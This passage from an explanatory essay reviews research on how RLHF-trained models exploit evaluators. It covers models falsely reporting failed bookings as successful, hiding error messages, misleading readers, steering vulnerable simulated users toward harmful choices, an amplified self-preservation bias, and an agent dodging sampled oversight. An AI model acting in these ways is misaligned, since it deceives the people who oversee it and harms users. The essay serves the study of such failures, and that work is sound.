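Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent. To test whether GPT-4.1 simply favoured the word "AI", Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with nearly the same content, and it chose the one without the word 79.4 per cent of the time. They also asked 20 people to pick the best and worst answers to 50 prompts each. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 36.05 per cent of these cases, and only the rejected one in 1.31 per cent. The people judged sensibly, since the answers about AI really were better, but when only one of the two answers mentioned AI, they almost always preferred it.

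The reward model learned to give higher scores for the keyword itself. In 1,000 new pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the answer that mentioned AI higher 76.9 per cent of the time. The average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without. Under the formula above, this gap of 0.61 means that people would be predicted to choose the answer with the keyword about 65 per cent of the time.

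Hahm and colleagues then trained the model on these rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned AI.

| Experiment | Before | After |
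|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, model trained without the trigger phrase | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Best of 16, AI answers only slightly better than the others | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| PPO on the biased comparisons, ordinary Qwen3-4B model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on the biased comparisons, ordinary Llama-3.2-3B model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The third row shows the mechanism most simply. If the reward model always preferred answers that mentioned AI, the one it picked from four would lack the keyword only if all four did, which has a probability of 0.546⁴, or 9 per cent. The share of picked answers with the keyword would then be 91 per cent, and the measured share was 81.6 per cent. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

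The models in the last two rows had never learned to link quality with the keyword, so the biased comparisons alone caused the increase. When Hahm and colleagues made just 5 per cent of an ordinary dataset consist of pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned AI, the amplification was about as strong as with the original biased dataset.

The keyword is harmless, but the same procedure amplified nine other biases, including claims that one sex is superior, praise of militarism, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and an inclination towards self-preservation.

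Even an accurate reward model spreads the bias here, because the model generating the answers produces no good ones without it. Hahm and colleagues tested four independent reward models that had not been trained on the biased comparisons. All four scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar, but best-of-N sampling still increased the share of answers about AI.

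Other remedies either failed or limited quality along with the bias. With WARM, one of three kinds of reward model designed to resist exploitation, every answer ended up mentioning AI. With the other two, InfoRM and RRM, the share peaked at 59 and 67 per cent, but answers also improved much less. Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole process, each time adding comparisons between answers from the best model so far. By the fifth round, the bias grew and quality improved much more slowly. Nearly all of the best model's answers already mentioned AI, so the new comparisons did not strengthen the reward model's preference for the word.

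One possible warning sign was that the model's answers to prompts with the trigger phrase fell into two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low. A detector based on this pattern correctly identified "can you" as the trigger, but its false positive rate of 56 per cent is too high for practical use.

The main limitation is that the researchers trained the link between quality and bias into the model, and the quality gap was extreme in most of the experiments. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. The experiments are strong evidence of what RLHF does with a link once it exists, but they provide little evidence of how often such links occur.

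Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, may be a natural example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy depends on whether agreement correlates with high reward in the answers the model gives before RLHF. To a first approximation, sycophancy increases if answers that agree earn more reward on average than answers that don't. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward on average. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β a small number, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the share of agreeing answers rises by about β × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5. For β = 0.1, that is about one percentage point. If agreeing earned less on average, the share would fall.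 Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase.

Deployed chatbots have been sycophantic, but Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much of this RLHF had caused. It is well established in experiments that a model's own answers influence its training, but it is still uncertain how much this explains the behavior of deployed systems.

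### Working out of the evaluator's sight

Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgments of two-dimensional images. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the evaluators' viewpoint, because they couldn't distinguish this from grasping in the images.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In one example, an assistant can install software and suppress error messages, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have failed and hidden the errors.

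Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half of the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with visible errors −2, a hidden failure −4 and a skipped installation 0. When the evaluator sees an empty log, they think there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
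|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train this assistant to hide errors as long as the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was below one half. In Lang and colleagues' simulation, which used different numbers, the behaviour switched exactly where their formula predicted.

Part of the problem is that the evaluator doesn't become suspicious enough as training changes the assistant. Once the assistant always hides errors, every empty log conceals a failure. An evaluator who knew this would value an empty log at −4 and arrive at the true average of 1. Lang and colleagues confirm that an evaluator who knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

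They call the assistant's behaviour *deceptive inflation*, because it raises the assistant's score by increasing how much evaluators overestimate its work. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, where the assistant gives up real value to keep evaluators from underestimating its work. For example, an assistant with a distrustful user might fill the log with details that the user would rather not read.

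Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators' blind spots lead RLHF to a policy that isn't truly the best, at least one of two failures must occur: on average, evaluators overestimate that policy more than the best one, or they underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A worse policy can therefore look better than the best one only if its overestimate minus its underestimate is larger.

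Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four simulated cases where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. It found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from any amount of feedback how the user values each outcome separately. An undetectable sensor attack likewise makes two different situations produce the same readings. In practice, developers would also have to work out the evaluators' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

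For some time, the best-known experiment with real evaluators was in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences from a public chatbot site. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

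| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators' false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions with the specialised reward model and by 18.3 for the programs. Evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. According to Wen and colleagues, the question-answering model had got better at inventing or selecting evidence, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. A detector based on a model's internal activity had caught deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly, but here it did little better than chance.

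Later work has greatly weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short during training that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When they reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

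Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have favoured dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of the design. Even so, the experiment now seems to support a narrower claim than its title. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on the right answer, all it can learn is to sound convincing, and people then accept more wrong answers. The experiment provides little evidence about training in which the model and the reward model both have the information they need.

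In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model received the top rating for more than 80 per cent of its responses after RLHF, an increase of 48 per cent. On a marketplace test set, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims, and more often misled with literally true statements.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of paid evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that was already safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and within a few rounds of training the assistant was telling them that the booking had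 succeeded.

The evidence that RLHF rewards hidden failures consists of a proof, experiments with simulated evaluators, and a few experiments with real people. The evidence for deployed systems is only suggestive. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important, but that doesn't show that evaluators' blind spots were the cause.

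### Changing the person

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the false booking reports with a filter, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This changed what the user wanted, so the filter was less likely to flag the conversation.

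In a second task, simulated users wondered whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is the clearest case of a model changing the person who supplies its feedback, though the researchers concede the set-up is unrealistic.

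In a third task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Most real users wouldn't reward this, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users do so and gave those users a background that hinted at gullibility. Even when they were just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, because only the 2 per cent rewarded encouragement.

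Such targeting is hard to notice. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. When Williams and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning before answering, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice by the user's well-being and rarely stated a harmful motive. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

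All of these users were simulated. Paid evaluators are also harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. But training on users' ratings has already caused problems in deployed products, as Chandna and colleagues point out. The best-known case is probably an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company later wrote that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

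Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions had drifted out of line with reality. Those users rated the conversations favourably. This shows that a harmful influence can earn good ratings in a deployed system, but not that training on such ratings produced the influence.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI and human persuaders changed people's minds in almost 19,000 conversations. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table shows the shift in percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated.

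| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

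The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

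Evaluators may be subject to the same kind of influence. They often read an answer together with an argument for it, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, and a 300-word reply is not unusual. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the judgments of people who audit AI systems as a possible target, but they tested models that were instructed to persuade people about policies and donations. The claim that a model in training can shift its evaluators' standards in the same way still rests on analogy.

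Small effects may also matter more in training than in politics, because training compounds them. Suppose a phrase raises an answer's chance of approval from 50 to 51 per cent, and a developer repeatedly retrains the model on its approved answers. Each round multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase by 1.02. If the phrase starts in 10 per cent of answers, it appears in about 45 per cent after 100 rounds. Real training includes penalties and noise that could slow or stop this, but an influence too weak to notice in any one evaluator could still shape the model.

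### Tiring the evaluator

Mitchell and colleagues discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask their users to approve some of the steps. An agent produces plans, records and requests faster than anyone can review them, and users who face one request after another stop reading closely, which is called *approval fatigue*. Skills also fade when people use them less. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an *irony of automation*, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

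Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can feed back into training. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals contains even less information.

Suppose reviewers approve every good plan, and also approve 20 per cent of bad plans when alert and 80 per cent when tired. When reviewers tire, the gap in approval between good and bad plans falls from 80 to 20 percentage points, so the extra reward for making a good plan is only a quarter as large. If tired reviewers also prefer plans that are easy to skim, the reward for making plans that way grows. Approval then becomes a noisier measure of a plan's quality and also begins to measure how easy the plan is to skim.

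Some evidence supports the separate links in this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own accounts of fatigue, studies in which people accept incorrect automated suggestions, and research showing that developers who supervise coding agents rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Much of this evidence comes from deployed tools. But no experiment in their paper follows the whole loop, from tired approvals through training to an agent that makes its overseers less careful, and they describe the loop as potential.

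One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving faster than research on human attention can follow. Settling this requires measurements over time. They propose checking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows more signs of fatigue, but they give no results.

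## Whether the bounds for sensors apply to human evaluators

An estimator can correct q corrupted sensors if and only if every difference between two states shows up in more than 2q sensors. If p people all judge the quality of the same answer, the condition reduces to p > 2q, so accurate evaluators must outnumber inaccurate ones. This would justify relying on a large panel and a vote in RLHF only if evaluators fit the theorem's assumptions.

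### Evaluators as parts of a control loop

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries to AI. Analysts using the method model an organisation as control loops and look for ways each part could fail. In the paper's general model, a person is the controller and the AI is inside the controlled process, but in its hypothetical worked example people also act as the sensor. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the flags with information from other sources. The agent could defeat the sampling by predicting which chats staff will check and behaving well only on those, or by altering a chat so that the agent's decision looks correct. Barrett and colleagues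 say that their framework is not intended to address alignment.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, because much of the current work tests particular models and offers few general guarantees. His toy example treats a model's weights w as the state and a safety score y as the reading:

y = cᵀw + v,

where v is bell-curve noise and the vector c is known. This is the measurement equation from the power grid, with a single sensor.

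Neither work establishes that human evaluators behave like the sensors in the 2q theorem. That would take four premises:

- At most q channels are corrupted.
- The operator knows how an uncorrupted channel's reading depends on the state.
- Corruption changes the reading, not the thing it measures.
- The attacker is separate from the plant.

### At most q corrupted evaluators

The limit on corrupted channels fits an outside attacker fairly well. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants a reward model to favour certain outputs and can flip at most B of the comparisons the model learns from. The limit is realistic because malware reaches only some evaluators' computers, fake accounts take effort to create, and bribes cost money.

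Even so, a very small B can be enough. In an experiment on safety training for the language model LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3 per cent of the comparisons made the attack succeed almost every time, and existing defences barely helped. One effective method was to flip the comparisons most similar to the output the attacker wanted to promote.

This is less surprising if one counts only the comparisons that bear on the attacker's target. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and 400 concern that target, flipping 300 of those 400 corrupts 0.3 per cent of the data but three quarters of the relevant evidence. The other 99,600 comparisons are like thermometers in other rooms, which would not count towards the number of sensors in the 2q theorem either.

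A model in training can affect far more of the evidence, because every evaluator reads its answers. Imagine a panel of 101 evaluators, each wrong about 30 per cent of answers. If their errors are independent, the probability that a majority is wrong is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 51 to 101,

which is about 0.000013, or once in 80,000 votes. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the other 100 evaluators add nothing.

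| Source of the errors | One evaluator is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 30% | 0.0013% |
| 5% of answers fool everyone, other errors independent | 30% | 5% |
| All shared | 30% | 30% |

In the middle row, a small shared weakness makes the vote fail about 4,000 times as often as it would if errors were independent. Hiring 1,001 evaluators would not help, because the 5 per cent of answers that fool everyone would fool them too. On those answers q equals p, even if q is small on the others.

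Under the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can outvote q corrupt states because whether a report is false depends on the state in which the agent receives it. An answer that misleads people exposes every evaluator who reads it to the same error, so collecting more judgments doesn't provide an independent check.

Recent measurements of AI judges, which often stand in for human evaluators, show how large shared errors can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried about as much independent information as 2.18. The calculation uses the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors:

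effective number of judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel is worth 2.18 independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong at the same time on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test.

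*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten model judges had an effective number of 3.51, so even a unanimous verdict provided no more evidence than about 3.51 independent judges would. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. These results do not measure human panels, which may be more varied, but the judges' errors coincided even though no one was trying to deceive them.

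A developer could instead combine several alignment methods, hoping that they fail in different situations. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always coincide.

Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. RLHF, training on an AI's judgments, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels share five of these conditions, including that judging an answer may not be substantially easier than producing it. Some other combinations look better. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, shares only one condition with methods that read and alter a model's internal representations, namely that the model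 may generalise from its training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai base the comparison on their own reasoning and call it highly exploratory. It supports the point that additional methods are not necessarily independent, but it gives no estimate of how strongly real failures are correlated.

### A known sensor model

An estimator needs the matrix C to predict what each honest sensor would show in a given state. Engineers can find C by placing a sensor in known conditions. The counterpart of C in RLHF is the formula that links score gaps to evaluators' choices. This formula treats evaluators as interchangeable instruments that measure the same underlying quality with random errors. Under that assumption, one judgment per pair is enough, as Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions*, but then there is no second judgment to check the first against.

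Comparisons remove some biases. If an evaluator marks everything two points too low, the error cancels when they compare two answers. A habit of giving two extra points to long answers still biases the comparison when one answer is long and the other is short.

Wu tested how well people know their own judgments. He asked 50 people recruited online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After some choices, the page showed participants an answer, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, it showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and had earlier found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

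Evaluators failed to object to 91 per cent of the swaps, but they hadn't always adopted the new choice. In 21 per cent of the swaps, the justification praised features of the answer on display. In about 35 per cent it matched the answer the person had really chosen, and in about as many it was too vague to tell. The experiment suggests that asking evaluators to review their recorded choices would catch few errors. It doesn't show that 91 per cent of labels are unreliable, because Wu made the swaps himself, while an ordinary rating platform records the original click.

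The same participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A false thermometer reading that is 3 degrees off stands out when accurate thermometers differ by a tenth of a degree, but a false judgment doesn't stand out when honest evaluators disagree this often. Wu, Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a person screening labels for poisoned data can't tell a malicious one from an unusual preference.

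Wu also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. For the small model, the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were flipped. For the large model, it halved at about 33 per cent. Accuracy on untouched test comparisons, the usual measure of a reward model, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent.

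The formula for evaluators' choices shows why the two measures differ. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1, so that evaluators choose the better one 73 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer wins 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 63.8 per cent of comparisons. The reward model that best fits these data has a gap of ln(0.638/0.362) = 0.57. The better answer still has the higher score, so the pair counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but the gap is 43 per cent smaller. The size of the gap matters because training balances it against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

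Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half of the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, much as the biased thermostat displayed the target temperature while the room was cold.

The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. Flipping the 30 per cent of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a concern because a trained model would probably influence more judgments among close calls than among clear ones. Statistical tests detected the corruption even at 10 per cent, but they required several retrained models or a reward model known to be clean, which is in effect a trusted sensor.

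These experiments did not include full reinforcement learning, and the picks were judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Larger reward models may also tolerate more errors. Still, the explanation through score gaps is simple enough that accuracy is probably a weak warning sign for other reward models too.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't supply a known sensor model either. Wu calmly told fifteen AI models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine of them corrected this almost every time. But when he described their choice correctly and then said he thought the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time. Such a judge's response therefore depends on what people say to it as well as on the answers.

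### Corruption that leaves the measured thing alone

When an AI system learns from people's satisfaction, its actions can change what satisfies them, whereas a faulty thermometer doesn't change what temperature the occupants want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change which state the person is in. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100. Showing him one at every step therefore gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If doing nothing is worth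 0, a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he judges it at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead.

Every rating in this example is accurate. Bob really does dislike the first conspiracy theory and like the tenth. An estimator with no corrupted sensors would recover his preferences perfectly at every step, and the system would still have done something the original Bob objected to. The 2q theorem remains true, but it does not determine whether Bob's original preferences or his later ones should set the target.

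Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, and find a flaw in each. Four of them show the difficulty:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off after a few steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converting him pays off even in a single step |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind |
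| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | The system may not be allowed to do anything |

They consider standard RLHF closest to the second row, because people compare answers after reading them, by which point any persuasion has already happened. Making a system short-sighted doesn't remove the problem. An exaggerated headline gets the click at once and loses the reader's trust only later, so a system that considers only a single step still has an incentive to write it.

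People welcome some influence, and they go to a teacher or a therapist partly to change. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems good, so one can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is. They doubt that a definitive notion of the best behaviour exists, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs, as people who help one another do. The later paper *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as the task of measuring and governing AI's influence on how preferences form, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis from one user to whole populations.

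How far this undermines the premise depends on the setting. A paid evaluator who compares two answers about tax law is unlikely to acquire new values in the process. A user who talks to a companion chatbot every day and rates its replies is much closer to Bob. But judging can itself have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's choices and the switches influenced their later choices, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.

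### An attacker separate from the plant

The classical attacker is an intruder with their own aims, but in RLHF the misleading answers come from the plant itself, the model being trained, and the controller's corrections can make them more common. *Artificial Id* (2026), a study of AI agents that adapt to what they observe, distinguishes an outside party who corrupts an agent's observations from an agent that influences its own reward. It leaves open whether the analysis of reward tampering applies to outside corruption, the case it studies, so it is uncertain whether results for either problem apply to the other.

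False readings from a trained system become more frequent as the developer relies on them more, which isn't usually true of an intruder's false readings. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers contain a trick that makes the reward model score them above any honest answer. If a developer samples N answers independently and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance of picking a tricky answer is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1 per cent for one answer and about 63 per cent for 100.

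| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one contains the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |

The entries are 1 − 0.99ᴺ. In the thermostat with a fixed bias b, the room ended up at most b degrees off, however high the loop gain. Here, stronger correction increases the corruption itself, so no such limit applies until the trick appears in every answer.

The usual defences are also much less useful for human evaluators. Engineers can keep an attacker away from a sensor's channel by encrypting the link, signing the readings or putting the sensor behind a locked door. But an evaluator has to read the model's answer to judge it, so the model's output has to enter the channel. The closest match to this situation in control engineering is the covert attack.

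In other respects a developer is better off than a plant operator. Developers can stop the training, return to an earlier version, limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and have a different evaluator judge the same answer, whereas an operator can't rerun a past intrusion with one sensor replaced. Developers can also reduce the pressure, as the table shows. Quantilisation, which picks at random among good options, is designed to do this. Everitt and colleagues note that it still applies when a person's misjudgment causes the error, because its guarantee doesn't depend on where the corruption comes from.

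### Do the impossibility results transfer?

All four premises fail at least partly for a model in training. Roughly speaking, only the impossibility results still apply, because they need fewer assumptions than the guarantees do. But the two kinds of result also depend on different assumptions.

A guarantee covers every corruption in some class, such as arbitrary false readings from up to q sensors, and holds in practice only if the actual corruption stays within that class. An impossibility proof needs only two situations that differ in a way that matters but produce the same readings. Both situations remain possible if the class of corruptions is enlarged, so the proof still holds, though the guarantee may not. The proof also holds if the operator knows less, because if no estimator can tell two states apart when it knows C exactly, none can when it has to guess C.

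The class for human evaluators is larger in several ways, because errors can affect the whole panel and the preferences themselves can move. But it is smaller in one way, because a corrupted sensor can report any number, while a misleading answer can't make people believe just anything. Suppose evaluators rate answers from 0 to 10 and no trick can shift a rating by more than 2 points. An answer rated 9 is then truly better than one rated 4, even if every evaluator has been fooled. The sensor theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't limit how far a report can be from the truth. Everitt and colleagues rejected such limits for broken reward sensors. A limit seems more plausible for short factual answers that people can check, though nobody has established one.

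The impossibility results for sensors apply to human evaluators case by case, wherever someone can show two situations that the evaluators cannot tell apart. An assistant that hides its error messages is one such case, because no number of evaluators reading the same log can tell whether there were errors to hide. The general theorem about corrupt rewards is too pessimistic to describe most human judgments because it allows any corruption.

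*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) models each rating from a panel of evaluators as the true reward plus a systematic bias plus random noise. In this model, if the biases make a worse action look best on average, an agent that successfully learns to maximise the ratings will settle on that action and lose the difference in true reward at every step from then on. Methods that weight evaluators by how often they agree with the consensus fail in the same way when the biased evaluators are in the majority.

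They then restore a guarantee by adding an assumption. Now and then the agent can check a rating against a reliable fact or rule, and it reduces an evaluator's weight by a factor that depends on the size of their error. If honest evaluators come closer to these checks than biased ones by a margin γ, the total weight of the biased group relative to the honest one after t checks is at most

(number biased/number honest) × e^(−ηγt),

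where η sets how strongly each error counts. With 80 biased evaluators, 20 honest ones and ηγ = 0.1, the ratio falls from 4 to below 0.03 after 50 checks. A majority of liars therefore loses, much as it does against a trusted sensor. But the margin has to exist. If evaluators are accurate on everything the agent can check and biased only on the rest, the weights never separate them. Nor can any weighting help if all 100 have the same bias.

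### A model in training as a weak attacker

The strongest reason to think the bounds are too pessimistic for human evaluators is that they describe a worst case and don't predict how often it happens. They assume an attacker who knows the plant, the estimator and the alarm, and who chooses the most damaging false measurements. A language model in training mostly finds by chance whatever raises its score. It has a limited number of attempts, a penalty for straying from its starting point, and often an honest way to earn the same reward. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's question-answering model, for instance, showed no sign of exploiting the reward when given the full stories. Fawzi and colleagues' estimator recovered the state in most trials even when more sensors were attacked than the number for which the theorem guarantees recovery on that plant, because the attacks were random.

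This offers limited comfort, for two reasons. First, evaluators can share errors even without an opponent, as the nine AI judges show, and selection then favours the answers that trigger those errors. Second, more training, more candidates per question and better knowledge of how people judge all bring a model closer to the worst case, so a safety margin measured on one model may not hold for the next. The simulated therapist that singled out the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful advice was a small model by current standards, and it already behaved more like an attacker choosing which sensors to corrupt than like random noise.

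A developer could measure where a given system lies between these extremes by increasing the selection pressure in stages. At each stage, careful outside experts would check a sample of the winning answers, and the developer would record how often the whole panel had approved a wrong one. If that rate stayed flat, the errors could fairly be treated as independent, and a larger panel would help. If it rose, as in the table of tricks, more votes of the same kind would not help.

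## Ways to obtain evidence the trained system has not shaped

If every evaluator can be misled by the same answer, a developer needs evidence that the model's answers have not affected. Control engineers have the same need when an attacker may control most of the sensors. They secure a few sensors, compare readings over time, add instruments that work on a different principle, and look for signs of tampering. AI researchers have tried a counterpart of each method.

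### Tasks with known answers

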